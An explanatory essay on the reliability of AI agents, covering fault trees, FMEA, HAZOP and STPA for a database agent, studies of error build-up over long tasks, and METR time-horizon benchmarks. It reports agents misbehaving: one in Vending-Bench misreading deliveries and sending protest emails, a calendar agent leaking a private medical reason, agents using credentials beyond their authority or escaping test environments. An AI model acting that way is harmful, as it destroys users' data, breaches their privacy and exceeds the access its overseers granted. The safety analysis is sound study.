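├─ Permission gate lets the command through               0.05
├─ Employee approves the command                          0.2
└─ Backup cannot be restored                              0.02
```

The four events meet at an AND gate, whose output occurs only if all of its inputs do. An OR gate needs just one of its inputs, and a voting gate needs a set number of them, such as two out of three. When the inputs to an AND gate are independent, their probabilities multiply:

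0.001 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0000002

The agent therefore destroys a customer's records in one of every 5 million tasks. At 10,000 tasks a day across all customers, that is one loss about every 500 days.

The general rule for an AND gate multiplies the probability of one event by the probability of the next, given that the earlier one has happened, so the events need not be independent. The 0.05 must therefore be the permission gate's miss rate on destructive commands sent to the wrong target, which may be much worse than its miss rate on commands in general, and the 0.2 must be the employee's error rate on commands that have already passed the permission gate. Frequent requests for confirmation make people less attentive, as Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. If the employee trusts the permission gate and approves 60% of the bad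 commands that reach the screen, the interval between losses falls from 500 days to 167.

An event tree uses the same numbers as a fault tree but works forward from an initiating event, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. In the database example, the agent sends about 10 destructive commands to the wrong target each day. One gets past the permission gate every two days, and one gets past the employee every ten. The backup then restores the database in 49 out of 50 cases. The operator should therefore have to restore a database about every ten days, and can check that prediction long before the first permanent loss. If the operator has to restore one every other day, at least one of the first three probabilities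 is too low.

The backup's 0.02 also needs a source. A broken backup does no harm until someone needs it, so the fault can go unnoticed until the next restore test. For a component like this, Jahanian gives the average probability of finding it broken as

q = 1 − (1 − exp(−λτ))/(λτ)

where λ is the failure rate and τ the time between tests, provided that repairs are quick. If a backup breaks silently about once in 25 months and the operator tests it every month, q is 2%. With one test a year, q is 21%, and the customers lose records about every 49 days.

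### One credential for two safeguards

Now suppose that in 1% of deployments, a single credential opens both the permission gate and the backup store. An agent holding it can get a destructive command past the permission gate and destroy the backup too. This is a common-cause failure, one cause that disables several safeguards at once. It appears twice in the new tree:

```
Customer records irrecoverably destroyed                  AND
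├─ W  Agent sends destructive command to wrong target     0.001
├─ Command gets past the permission gate                  OR
│  ├─ G  Permission gate misses it                        0.05
│  └─ S  Shared credential                                0.01
├─ E  Employee approves the command                       0.2
└─ Backup is lost                                         OR
   ├─ B  Backup cannot be restored                        0.02
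   └─ S  Shared credential (same event)                   0.01
```

Calculating this tree one gate at a time gives the wrong answer because it treats the failure of one credential as two independent events. With this method, the OR gates come to 5.95% and 2.98%, and multiplying everything gives 3.5 losses in 10 million tasks, or one about every 282 days.

The remedy is to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that together cause the top event. Jahanian describes a procedure that starts at the top and replaces each gate with its inputs. Inputs to an AND gate stay together in one row, while an OR gate creates a new row for each input. Here the procedure gives four rows: WEGB, WEGS, WESB and WES. The middle two contain all of WES plus an event that isn't needed, so the analyst deletes them. Two minimal cut sets remain:

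| Minimal cut set | Probability per task |
|---|---|
| Wrong target, permission gate misses, employee approves, backup fails | 2 in 10 million |
| Wrong target, employee approves, shared credential | 20 in 10 million |

Adding the two probabilities gives 22 in 10 million, a slight overestimate because it double-counts the rare tasks in which both sets occur. Engineers use this shortcut, called the rare-event approximation, because the exact formula becomes unwieldy for large trees. The average risk has risen about elevenfold, to about one loss every 45 days.

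No customer's deployment has that average rate. Suppose there are 100 customers, each with 100 tasks a day, and one of them has the shared credential. That customer loses records in 2 of every 10,000 tasks, or about once in 50 days. The other 99 customers together lose records about once in 505 days.

### Which event to improve

In the original tree, halving any of the four probabilities halves the risk, so the operator should choose whichever is cheapest to halve. The shared credential changes the choice:

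| Change | Days between losses, no shared credential | Days between losses, credential shared in 1% of deployments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 45 |
| Halve the agent's wrong-target rate | 1,000 | 91 |
| Halve the employee's error rate | 1,000 | 91 |
| Halve the permission gate's miss rate | 1,000 | 48 |
| Halve the backup's failure rate | 1,000 | 48 |
| Give every backup store its own credential | no change | 500 |

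Improving the permission gate is almost useless while the credential is shared. Nicoletti and colleagues define a minimal path set as a smallest set of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event won't occur. Even a permission gate that never missed would not guarantee this by itself, because every minimal path set that contains G also contains S.

Jahanian's own example shows the same concentration of risk. A safety system's three sensors, logic unit, relay and two valves form seven minimal cut sets. The failure of both valves accounts for about 95% of the system's failure probability, so better sensors would hardly help. The calculation assumes that the two identical valves fail independently. If even 1% of valve failures affected both, the system's failure probability would more than double.

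### Probabilities that change with the input

The agent's 0.001 is harder to establish than a valve's failure rate because it depends on what the customers ask for. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, compare this to the way hardware's failure probability varies with temperature. They propose calculating an upper bound on a classifier's error rate and using it to calculate the hazard rate of the whole system. The comparison is optimistic, because an engineer can measure temperature with a gauge, but no single measurement can capture all the ways requests to an agent differ. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that the best bounds available in 2020 were orders of magnitude away from measured error rates.

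Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, put the dependence on inputs into the definition. Their error probability is

λ = Σ Op(x) × I(x)

where Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and I(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. (For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.) Op is the operational profile, a description of how people will use the system. In one test on artificial data, a classifier's error rate was 0.30% when every region of possible inputs counted equally. It was 0.49% when Dong and colleagues weighted the regions by how often inputs fell in them, because the inputs clustered where the classifier was weakest.

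The effect can be much larger in the database example. Suppose 95% of tasks are routine, with a wrong-target rate of 0.02%, and 5% move data between servers, with a rate of 1.62%. The average is 0.1%, as in the tree. But if a customer is replacing its servers and half of its tasks move data, its rate is 0.82%, about eight times the average. An operator could build a separate tree for each kind of task if it has enough records to estimate the numbers.

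Unfamiliar tasks may also cause the permission gate to fail, especially if it is a language model. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they are conditionally independent, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) addresses the same problem outside language models, using a fault tree for a learned component and a detector meant to flag inputs unlike its training data. The tree has a basic event for a late answer from each component, and the analysis treats the two delays as dependent when they concern the same input.

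Gansch and Adee (2023), who work on automated driving at Bosch, argue in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* that ordinary gates are too rigid for such systems because, in a gate, the causes fully determine the effect. They prefer a Bayesian network, in which each event has its own probability for every combination of its causes. They combine it with evidence theory, which lets analysts leave some probability unassigned when they lack knowledge. The shared-credential calculation is a small Bayesian network, since it finds the risk with and without the credential and then averages the two. In a larger network, an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues point out that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated ones.

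### Events missing from the tree

Calculation cannot correct for a cause that the analyst never thought of. Gansch and Adee call this problem ontological uncertainty. Their example is an astronomer who models two planets, measures them more and more precisely, and then finds that a third planet is pulling on both.

In the database example, a customer might ask the agent to cut storage costs. The agent shortens how long the storage service keeps old files, and a month later the service deletes both the records and their backups. The agent never issues a destructive command for the permission gate to block. If this happened once in a million tasks, it would cause five times as many losses as everything in the original tree.

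In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues consider the problem worse for general-purpose AI than for machinery because the AI can discover new ways to fail while it is running. They compare it to a control system that could rewrite its own logic. This is a serious objection to a fault tree for an agent that can run any command on a server, but a much weaker one for an agent whose only tool looks up invoices. Doshi and colleagues recommend agents with a single narrow task partly because people can write precise safety requirements for them. Removing a tool an agent doesn't need also removes ways to fail that the analyst might have missed.

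### Working forward from parts and deviations

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part or step could fail, then works forward to the consequences. It doesn't require anyone to choose a top event in advance, so it can find harms that the fault trees missed because nobody had thought of them.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) alongside a fault tree in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*. In their example, a model marks organs or tumours on a scan, and physicians decide on the treatment. Each cause of failure gets a score from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives its risk priority number. A model that isn't robust scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, twice the next-highest entries, while a hardware failure scores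 5. Mercolli and colleagues stress that the scores are only illustrative.

Their fault tree changes how the 240 should be interpreted. A wrong output from the model leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to notice it, so an AND gate joins the two events. In principle, the clinic could leave the model as it is and concentrate on the physicians' review, but Mercolli and colleagues advise against relying on a single barrier. Their caution is justified because the review protects patients only when physicians catch the model's errors, and a physician who sees the model's markings before studying the scan may well repeat those errors.

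Risk priority numbers are a crude guide to risk. On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, an occurrence score of 1 means less than 0.01% and a score of 10 means more than 5%, so a failure at least 500 times as frequent gets only ten times the score. They themselves ask whether multiplying the scores is meaningful. Risk priority numbers can help a team decide what to discuss first, but they can't replace the probabilities in a fault tree. FMEA also tends to hide connections between steps, such as the shared credential.

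Pan and colleagues' FMEA table for AI systems covers twelve failure modes, from drifting data to agents that escape a test environment. It lists causes, warning signs and controls but gives no scores. For unsafe actions, the causes include a mistaken target, excess permissions and no way to undo the action. The controls are minimal permissions, an independent gate, confirmation and rollback, which resemble the safeguards in the database tree.

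They also sort failures into four levels, which are easier to grasp with the database agent as the example:

| Level | Example for the database agent | A control from Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model mistakes the live database for the test copy | Validation |
| Operational loop | The agent skips its check of which server it is using | Validators and rollback |
| Agentic conduct | The agent uses a credential outside its authority | Minimal permissions and independent gates |
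| Network and governance | A second agent approves the deletion from the first agent's summary | Independent verification |

One incident can involve all four levels. The classification mainly helps teams avoid treating every incident as a fault in the model. Retraining the model might reduce the first kind of error but would leave the shared credential in place.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team of specialists looks for deviations from what the designers intended. They apply guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too late" to each part or flow in the design. For the deletion of old backups, "too early" would lead them to the shortened storage period that was missing from the tree.

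Dong and colleagues used HAZOP on a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables. They applied the guide phrase "wrong value" to the data passing from the robot's learned object detector to its route planner, and identified misclassification as a cause and erratic navigation and collision among the consequences. They then linked causes to consequences in chains of events and joined the chains with gates to form a fault tree for the robot coming too close to an underwater asset. Misclassification is one of the tree's basic events.

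Dong and colleagues also propose working backwards through such a tree, from a tolerable accident rate to the error rate that the model must meet. Suppose the database operator will tolerate one loss in ten years. At 10,000 tasks a day, the agent may then send a destructive command to the wrong target at most once in about 7,300 tasks. If 1% of deployments still share a credential, the limit is once in about 80,000 tasks. Dong and colleagues set no such figure for the robot. They would base it on the record of human divers and remote operators, but warn that the data may be lacking.

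### Accidents in which every part works

FMEA and HAZOP are both methods for finding departures from specification. Leveson (2026), who developed a rival method, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that finding such departures is no longer enough. Software usually causes accidents by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. Thomas, in an MIT thesis, uses the term "component interaction accidents" for accidents that arise between working parts.

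The database agent could permanently delete clients' records even if every part of the system met its specification. Suppose a customer asks it to remove inactive accounts, which the specification defines as accounts with no login for a year. Some paying clients never log in because their own software connects automatically, so their accounts meet the definition. The permission gate allows the deletion because the agent has permission to delete inactive accounts, and the employee approves it because the list matches the definition. The storage service erases the backups after 30 days, as the privacy policy requires. The first client complains on day 40, when the records can no longer be recovered.

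Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. They then look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances and write constraints to forbid them in those circumstances. For the database agent, a deletion is unsafe whenever no restorable backup exists outside the agent's reach. To enforce a constraint against such deletions, someone has to find out what the agent's credential can reach, which would reveal the shared credential. The constraint would also stop the storage service from erasing the last copy of accounts the agent had just deleted, though the privacy policy might then need an exception.

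Doshi and colleagues applied STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. Each tool works properly, but using them together causes harm. They start from what people value, such as privacy, and derive a requirement that notifications leave out private reasons unless the user authorises them. A program outside the agent can then enforce a rule that no email may contain event details that are private from its recipient. Other rules make certain tool calls compulsory, allow safe ones without confirmation, or refer doubtful ones to the user.

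Doshi and colleagues then built a formal model of the agent and used software to search it for leaks. The search found leaks without the rules and none with the rules in place, which still allowed the agent to reschedule meetings. This result is stronger than a low failure rate, but it covers only sequences of limited length in the model. It also relies on correct privacy labels. If the calendar service wrongly labels the appointment as public, the email still goes out. A wrong label therefore belongs in a fault tree as a basic event with a probability.

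*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument about controlling an untrustworthy AI system. STPA identified causes that an unstructured analysis might miss. This is good evidence for using some structured method, but weaker evidence for choosing STPA over a careful HAZOP or fault tree. Leveson says scientific comparisons of STPA with the older tools are only beginning.

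Leveson's criticism applies more to how engineers usually draw fault trees than to the logic of the trees. A basic event can be anything that either happens or doesn't, including "the definition of inactive leaves out automated clients". But someone has to think of the event first, and AND and OR gates don't help with that. STPA is better at finding such events, but it doesn't estimate how often they happen. She defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints instead of by probability. An operator using only STPA would learn that the shared credential is dangerous, but not whether to expect a loss in 45 days or 4,500. It makes sense to look for events with STPA or HAZOP and then put them in a fault tree to see which matter most.

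### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment models the paths to an accident, often with fault trees and event trees, and assigns probabilities to the steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the annual probability of a specific failure as an example result. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling of the most advanced models but does not define the term. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on its meaning. They compare two candidate approaches, one that estimates the probability and harm of written scenarios and one that uses Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds.

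In the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and trace paths from these to harms in society and back. They place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity instead of giving it a precise probability. Each band may span a factor of ten, and the assessors record the assumptions behind their choice. Such bands can't show that a system meets a target like the FAA's 10⁻⁹ per hour, but they fairly reflect what assessors know about harms with no precedent.

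Even the simple database tree would justify a wide band around its estimate of 500 days between losses. If each of its four probabilities could be three times too high or too low, and all the errors were in the same direction, the true interval could be anything from 6 days to 111 years. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, but the estimate could still easily be wrong by a factor of nine in either direction.

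Comparisons within the tree are more dependable. The cut set with the shared credential is ten times as likely as the one without it. The agent's and the employee's error rates appear in both cut sets and cancel out, so this ratio depends only on how common the shared credential is and how often the permission gate and the backup fail. An operator who doesn't know how often the agent picks the wrong target can still work out that separating the credentials would do as much good as making the agent eleven times more accurate.

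## Controlled experiments on errors in long tasks

The formula p^n assumes that an agent's hundredth step is as reliable as its first. This is hard to test with ordinary tasks, because longer ones often have harder steps too. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks in which each step is easy and only the number of steps changes.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed their task to separate carrying out a plan from making one. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In the simplest version, the model receives one word per turn, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the model needs, and the sequence of words is the plan.

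Step accuracy is the share of updates that are correct given the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Suppose the correct total so far is 50, the model's total is 40, and the next word is worth 7. If the model answers 47, the update counts as correct for step accuracy, but the run still counts as failed for task accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have a task accuracy of 86% after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs continued.

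Larger models lasted for more turns, although the smaller ones also had all the knowledge the task required. Looking up numbers and adding them were each much easier for the models than doing both together.

### How a model's mistakes affect its later steps

Accuracy per turn could decline because the transcript gets longer or because it fills with the model's own wrong answers. Language models learn to continue text, so earlier errors may lead to more errors. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, any decline since the first turn comes from length. Any further decline as the share of wrong answers increases comes from the errors.

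Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate over long tasks even when the history was clean, and that errors planted in the history reduced accuracy further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Scaling largely removed only the first effect. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but they still became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

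Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier errors on later accuracy. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right result instead of continuing the pattern. They also observed that the models' written reasoning did not refer to earlier answers.

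Self-conditioning can't explain why task accuracy fell so early, because it can only begin after a run's first mistake. But earlier mistakes may explain why step accuracy fell during long runs in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*. Agents in that study rarely recovered from an error, so late steps may look worse because more runs already contain one. Task success declined roughly as p^n predicts in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

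An error can also persist while every later step is correct. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the small model Qwen3-8B number a long series of records, then added 10 to one of the numbers in its transcript. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20.

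### Removing mistakes from the history

Gemma3 12B lasted longer on the running-sum task when it saw only the most recent turns, which hid its older mistakes. Each new total depends only on the previous one, so the model lost nothing it needed. But in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, shortening the context made success fall faster as tasks got longer, perhaps because it removed useful earlier work.

Sinha and colleagues also told models to recheck their previous total at every turn. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

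Editing the history is riskier when a mistake has changed something outside it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from 319 of these points, and the researchers measured how many of the next few entries they got right:

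| Change to the history | Entries right | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A truthful note gives the error and the correct value | 66% | 51% with an uninformative note |
| The earlier action is rewritten as if it had been correct | 44% | 50% with the original history |

The wrong value stayed in the grid in every case. A model has little reason to fix an entry after reading that it is already correct, which may explain the loss. But the note and the rewritten action also differed in position and apparent author, so the experiment doesn't show that truthfulness alone made the difference.

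A second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues also varied the state of the database. When a database change had not happened, a message reporting success instead of failure reduced the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change had happened, the success message raised the share from 38% to 49%.

### Whether the error rate is constant before the first mistake

The evidence for a constant error rate is mixed. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tested five models on three kinds of sequential reasoning, with problems of 5 to 50 steps, and found that accuracy fell roughly as it would with a constant error rate. *The Deterministic Horizon* found a faster decline on puzzles. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% on puzzles that needed 10 moves to 34% on those that needed 30, whereas a constant error rate would have reduced it to 47%. The model had to find the moves itself, though,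 so the longer puzzles may also have been harder to plan.

Serval's experiment suggests that whether errors become more frequent during a long task depends on the kind of step. Qwen3-8B had to number each of 400 records, process its contents, which included adding two numbers, and recognise any code that had appeared before. Over 20 runs, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, and its error rate in processing stayed between 0.37% and 0.49%. But the hazard rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

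Part of that rise came from the design, because a code could repeat after a gap of 300 records only late in the run. The model also began to report new codes as old ones, 39 times in the second half compared with once in the first. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the previously perfect numbering failed in all 20 runs. A constant error rate measured under one set of conditions may therefore not hold under another.

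Steps that look equally easy to a person may differ in difficulty for a model. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the full strategy for a puzzle in which two groups of pieces swap places. Most moves had error rates close to zero, but on the larger puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 failed more than half the time on a few moves. Different models tended to fail on different moves. Error rates were low throughout Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, which helps explain why voting on each move works well there.

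A task's length can also affect accuracy on its first steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on those steps. The longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the largest cause.

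An agent's chance of completing each step correctly, p, can depend on the number of steps in the task, n. Its error rate might be 0.1% at every step of a 100-step task and 0.2% at every step of a 200-step task. Its success rate would then fall faster with task length than p^n predicts for a fixed p, even though its error rate never rose during a run. Zhao shows that researchers generally can't detect this pattern from data on whether whole tasks succeeded, so they need to check the same intermediate steps in tasks of different lengths.

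### Reasoning models and newer results

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. The reasoning models of 2025 did far better:

| Model | Additions in one turn | Implied errors, if the rate is constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
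| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The task is also less sequential than they suggest, since a model given the whole list can in principle add many of the numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and again found that reasoning greatly increased the number of steps.

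Models from 2026 still do worse as tasks get longer, at least when the steps are harder than addition. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), models answered yes-or-no logic problems that required chains of deductions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored close to GPT-5.5, the best model, on problems with up to 12 deductions. Its accuracy then fell sharply between 14 and 16 deductions and was close to chance by 22. A constant error rate per deduction would produce a more gradual decline.

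*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D simulations. On one set of tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code fell to about a fifth of their short-task level by 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex software, so the decline depends partly on the tools around the model.

Error rates per step also differ widely between recent models. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) had models play a game of identifying an article by asking questions, where one wrong answer permanently misleads the questioner. Five leading models gave wrong answers in 0 to 3.5% of rounds, depending on the model and the number of articles, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 3.3% to 20.8%. With 16 articles, the five models gave no wrong answers in 40 games, but Opus 5 gave a wrong answer in five of its eight games.

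Fairly small models can nevertheless carry out long, exact procedures. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct. If the error rate was constant, it was about 0.25% per call.

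Another 71 runs on those servers never produced an answer, although some were development runs that the researchers had aborted. Nearly half of the 71 stopped within the first 24 calls, which suggests a high hazard at the start rather than a slow decline. Success also collapsed when the model could not see its earlier reasoning at each turn. The Qwen3 reasoning models had managed the running sum without seeing theirs, so the best way to handle old reasoning seems to depend on the model and task.

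### When models abandon a correct answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, to conversations. They used 700 questions from 39 academic subjects and nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct. They then challenged the model up to eight times with scripted follow-ups, for example by appealing to an expert, claiming that others disagreed, or being rude. A conversation failed when the model first gave a wrong answer. If the model was still correct after eight rounds, the conversation was counted as lasting at least that long, because it might have failed later. The data covered 36,951 turns.

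Abrupt changes in meaning from one prompt to the next were the strongest warning sign. For GPT-4o, Li and colleagues estimated that the hazard was about 4.7 times as high for each additional unit of change on their scale. The effect varied over the conversation, so this figure is only a rough average.

More surprisingly, a large total change over the conversation seemed to protect models. Li and colleagues interpret this as adaptation, but longer conversations have more time to accumulate change, so survival may have caused the high totals. In their own risk groups, moreover, the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed sooner, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group.

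The analysis may be more useful as an alarm. In a test on 140 recorded conversations, it warned of 76% of the 88 failures, typically two rounds ahead, and gave false alarms in 19% of the conversations that didn't fail. A simpler alarm based only on changes in meaning warned of 62% of failures and gave false alarms in 32% of the other conversations. Nobody used the warnings to intervene, so the test doesn't show how many failures they could have prevented. It is also a weak test of whether the hazard is constant, because the eight challenges put different kinds of pressure on the model.

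### Running a simulated business

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine business over roughly 2,000 messages. The individual decisions are simple, but Wang and colleagues note that runs can exceed 20 million tokens. Every model tested went off course in some runs because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model's context filling up.

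Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent treated its orders as delivered before they arrived, so it had nothing to put in the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist and then announced that the business was closing. When the simulation kept charging fees, the agent sent urgent emails protesting them. Waiting for the delivery would probably have solved the original problem.

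Later simulations are longer and more complicated. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 covers a full year and adds suppliers who try to exploit the agent. In *E-Commerce Bench*, agents manage up to four online shops that share a warehouse. According to *AutoVend* (2026), such benchmarks mainly judge an agent by its accumulated economic results.

A final bank balance is a poor measure of reliability. An agent that makes good profits for ten months and then stops ordering stock can finish with the same balance as one that makes modest profits all year. To estimate a hazard rate, researchers would need the date of the first serious failure in each run. The Vending-Bench simulations also use language models to write suppliers' replies, so two runs of the same length can differ in difficulty.

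### Planning, tools and recovery

The running-sum task leaves out much of what real agents have to do, such as choosing a plan, selecting from many possible actions and handling unexpected results from tools. Real tasks may also have several correct ways to finish. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for reliable work on long real-world tasks.

The researchers looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from more realistic benchmarks, where agents had searched for information, shopped online or done household tasks in a text-based world. About 20% of failures on the information tasks resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on the shopping tasks and 48% on the household tasks. These are rough estimates, because they had to judge from written descriptions whether an earlier mistake had led to the later ones.

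Task accuracy on the running sum also gives no credit for recovery. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined 2,790 runs by agents that search for and combine information, and found at least one error in 36.9% of the successful runs. Some of those agents corrected the error, while others reached the right answer despite it. All of those runs would have counted as failures under the running sum's rules.

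## Benchmark results: how success falls as tasks get longer

The best-known measurements of how agents cope with longer realistic tasks come from METR, which runs agents on software work of very different lengths.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it has a stated chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark each attempt as a success or a failure. METR pays professionals in those fields to do the tasks and sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.

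The agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, the curve is a falling S. Solving it for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

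p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 50% the second factor is 1, so the horizon is h. At p = 80% the horizon is a quarter of h if the slope is 1, but only a tenth of h if the slope is 0.6. The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR warned in January 2026 that getting better at very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because this flattens the whole curve.

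The hours in a time horizon are hours of human labour, though people often misread them as the time an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish several times faster than humans. METR also requires a long task to be one coherent piece of work, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This leaves out part of long-horizon dependability, because a 50% horizon gives little idea of whether an agent can complete 1,000 separate one-hour jobs without a failure. For an even chance of doing so, it needs a success rate of 99.93% per job.

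### The newest figures

On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the others. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, though neither model had changed.

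| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figures for the first five models date from January 2026, before METR corrected a fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the interval's width to a shortage of tasks hard enough for the model. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task suite.

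METR published an updated time horizon plot on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

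Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore describes work that a program can check, and may not apply to other kinds of work.

### How good a ruler human time is

Measurements of how long tasks take humans are noisy. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than METR's figures for them, because the highest values in noisy data are often overestimates. METR roughly calculated that accounting for this noise would cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%.

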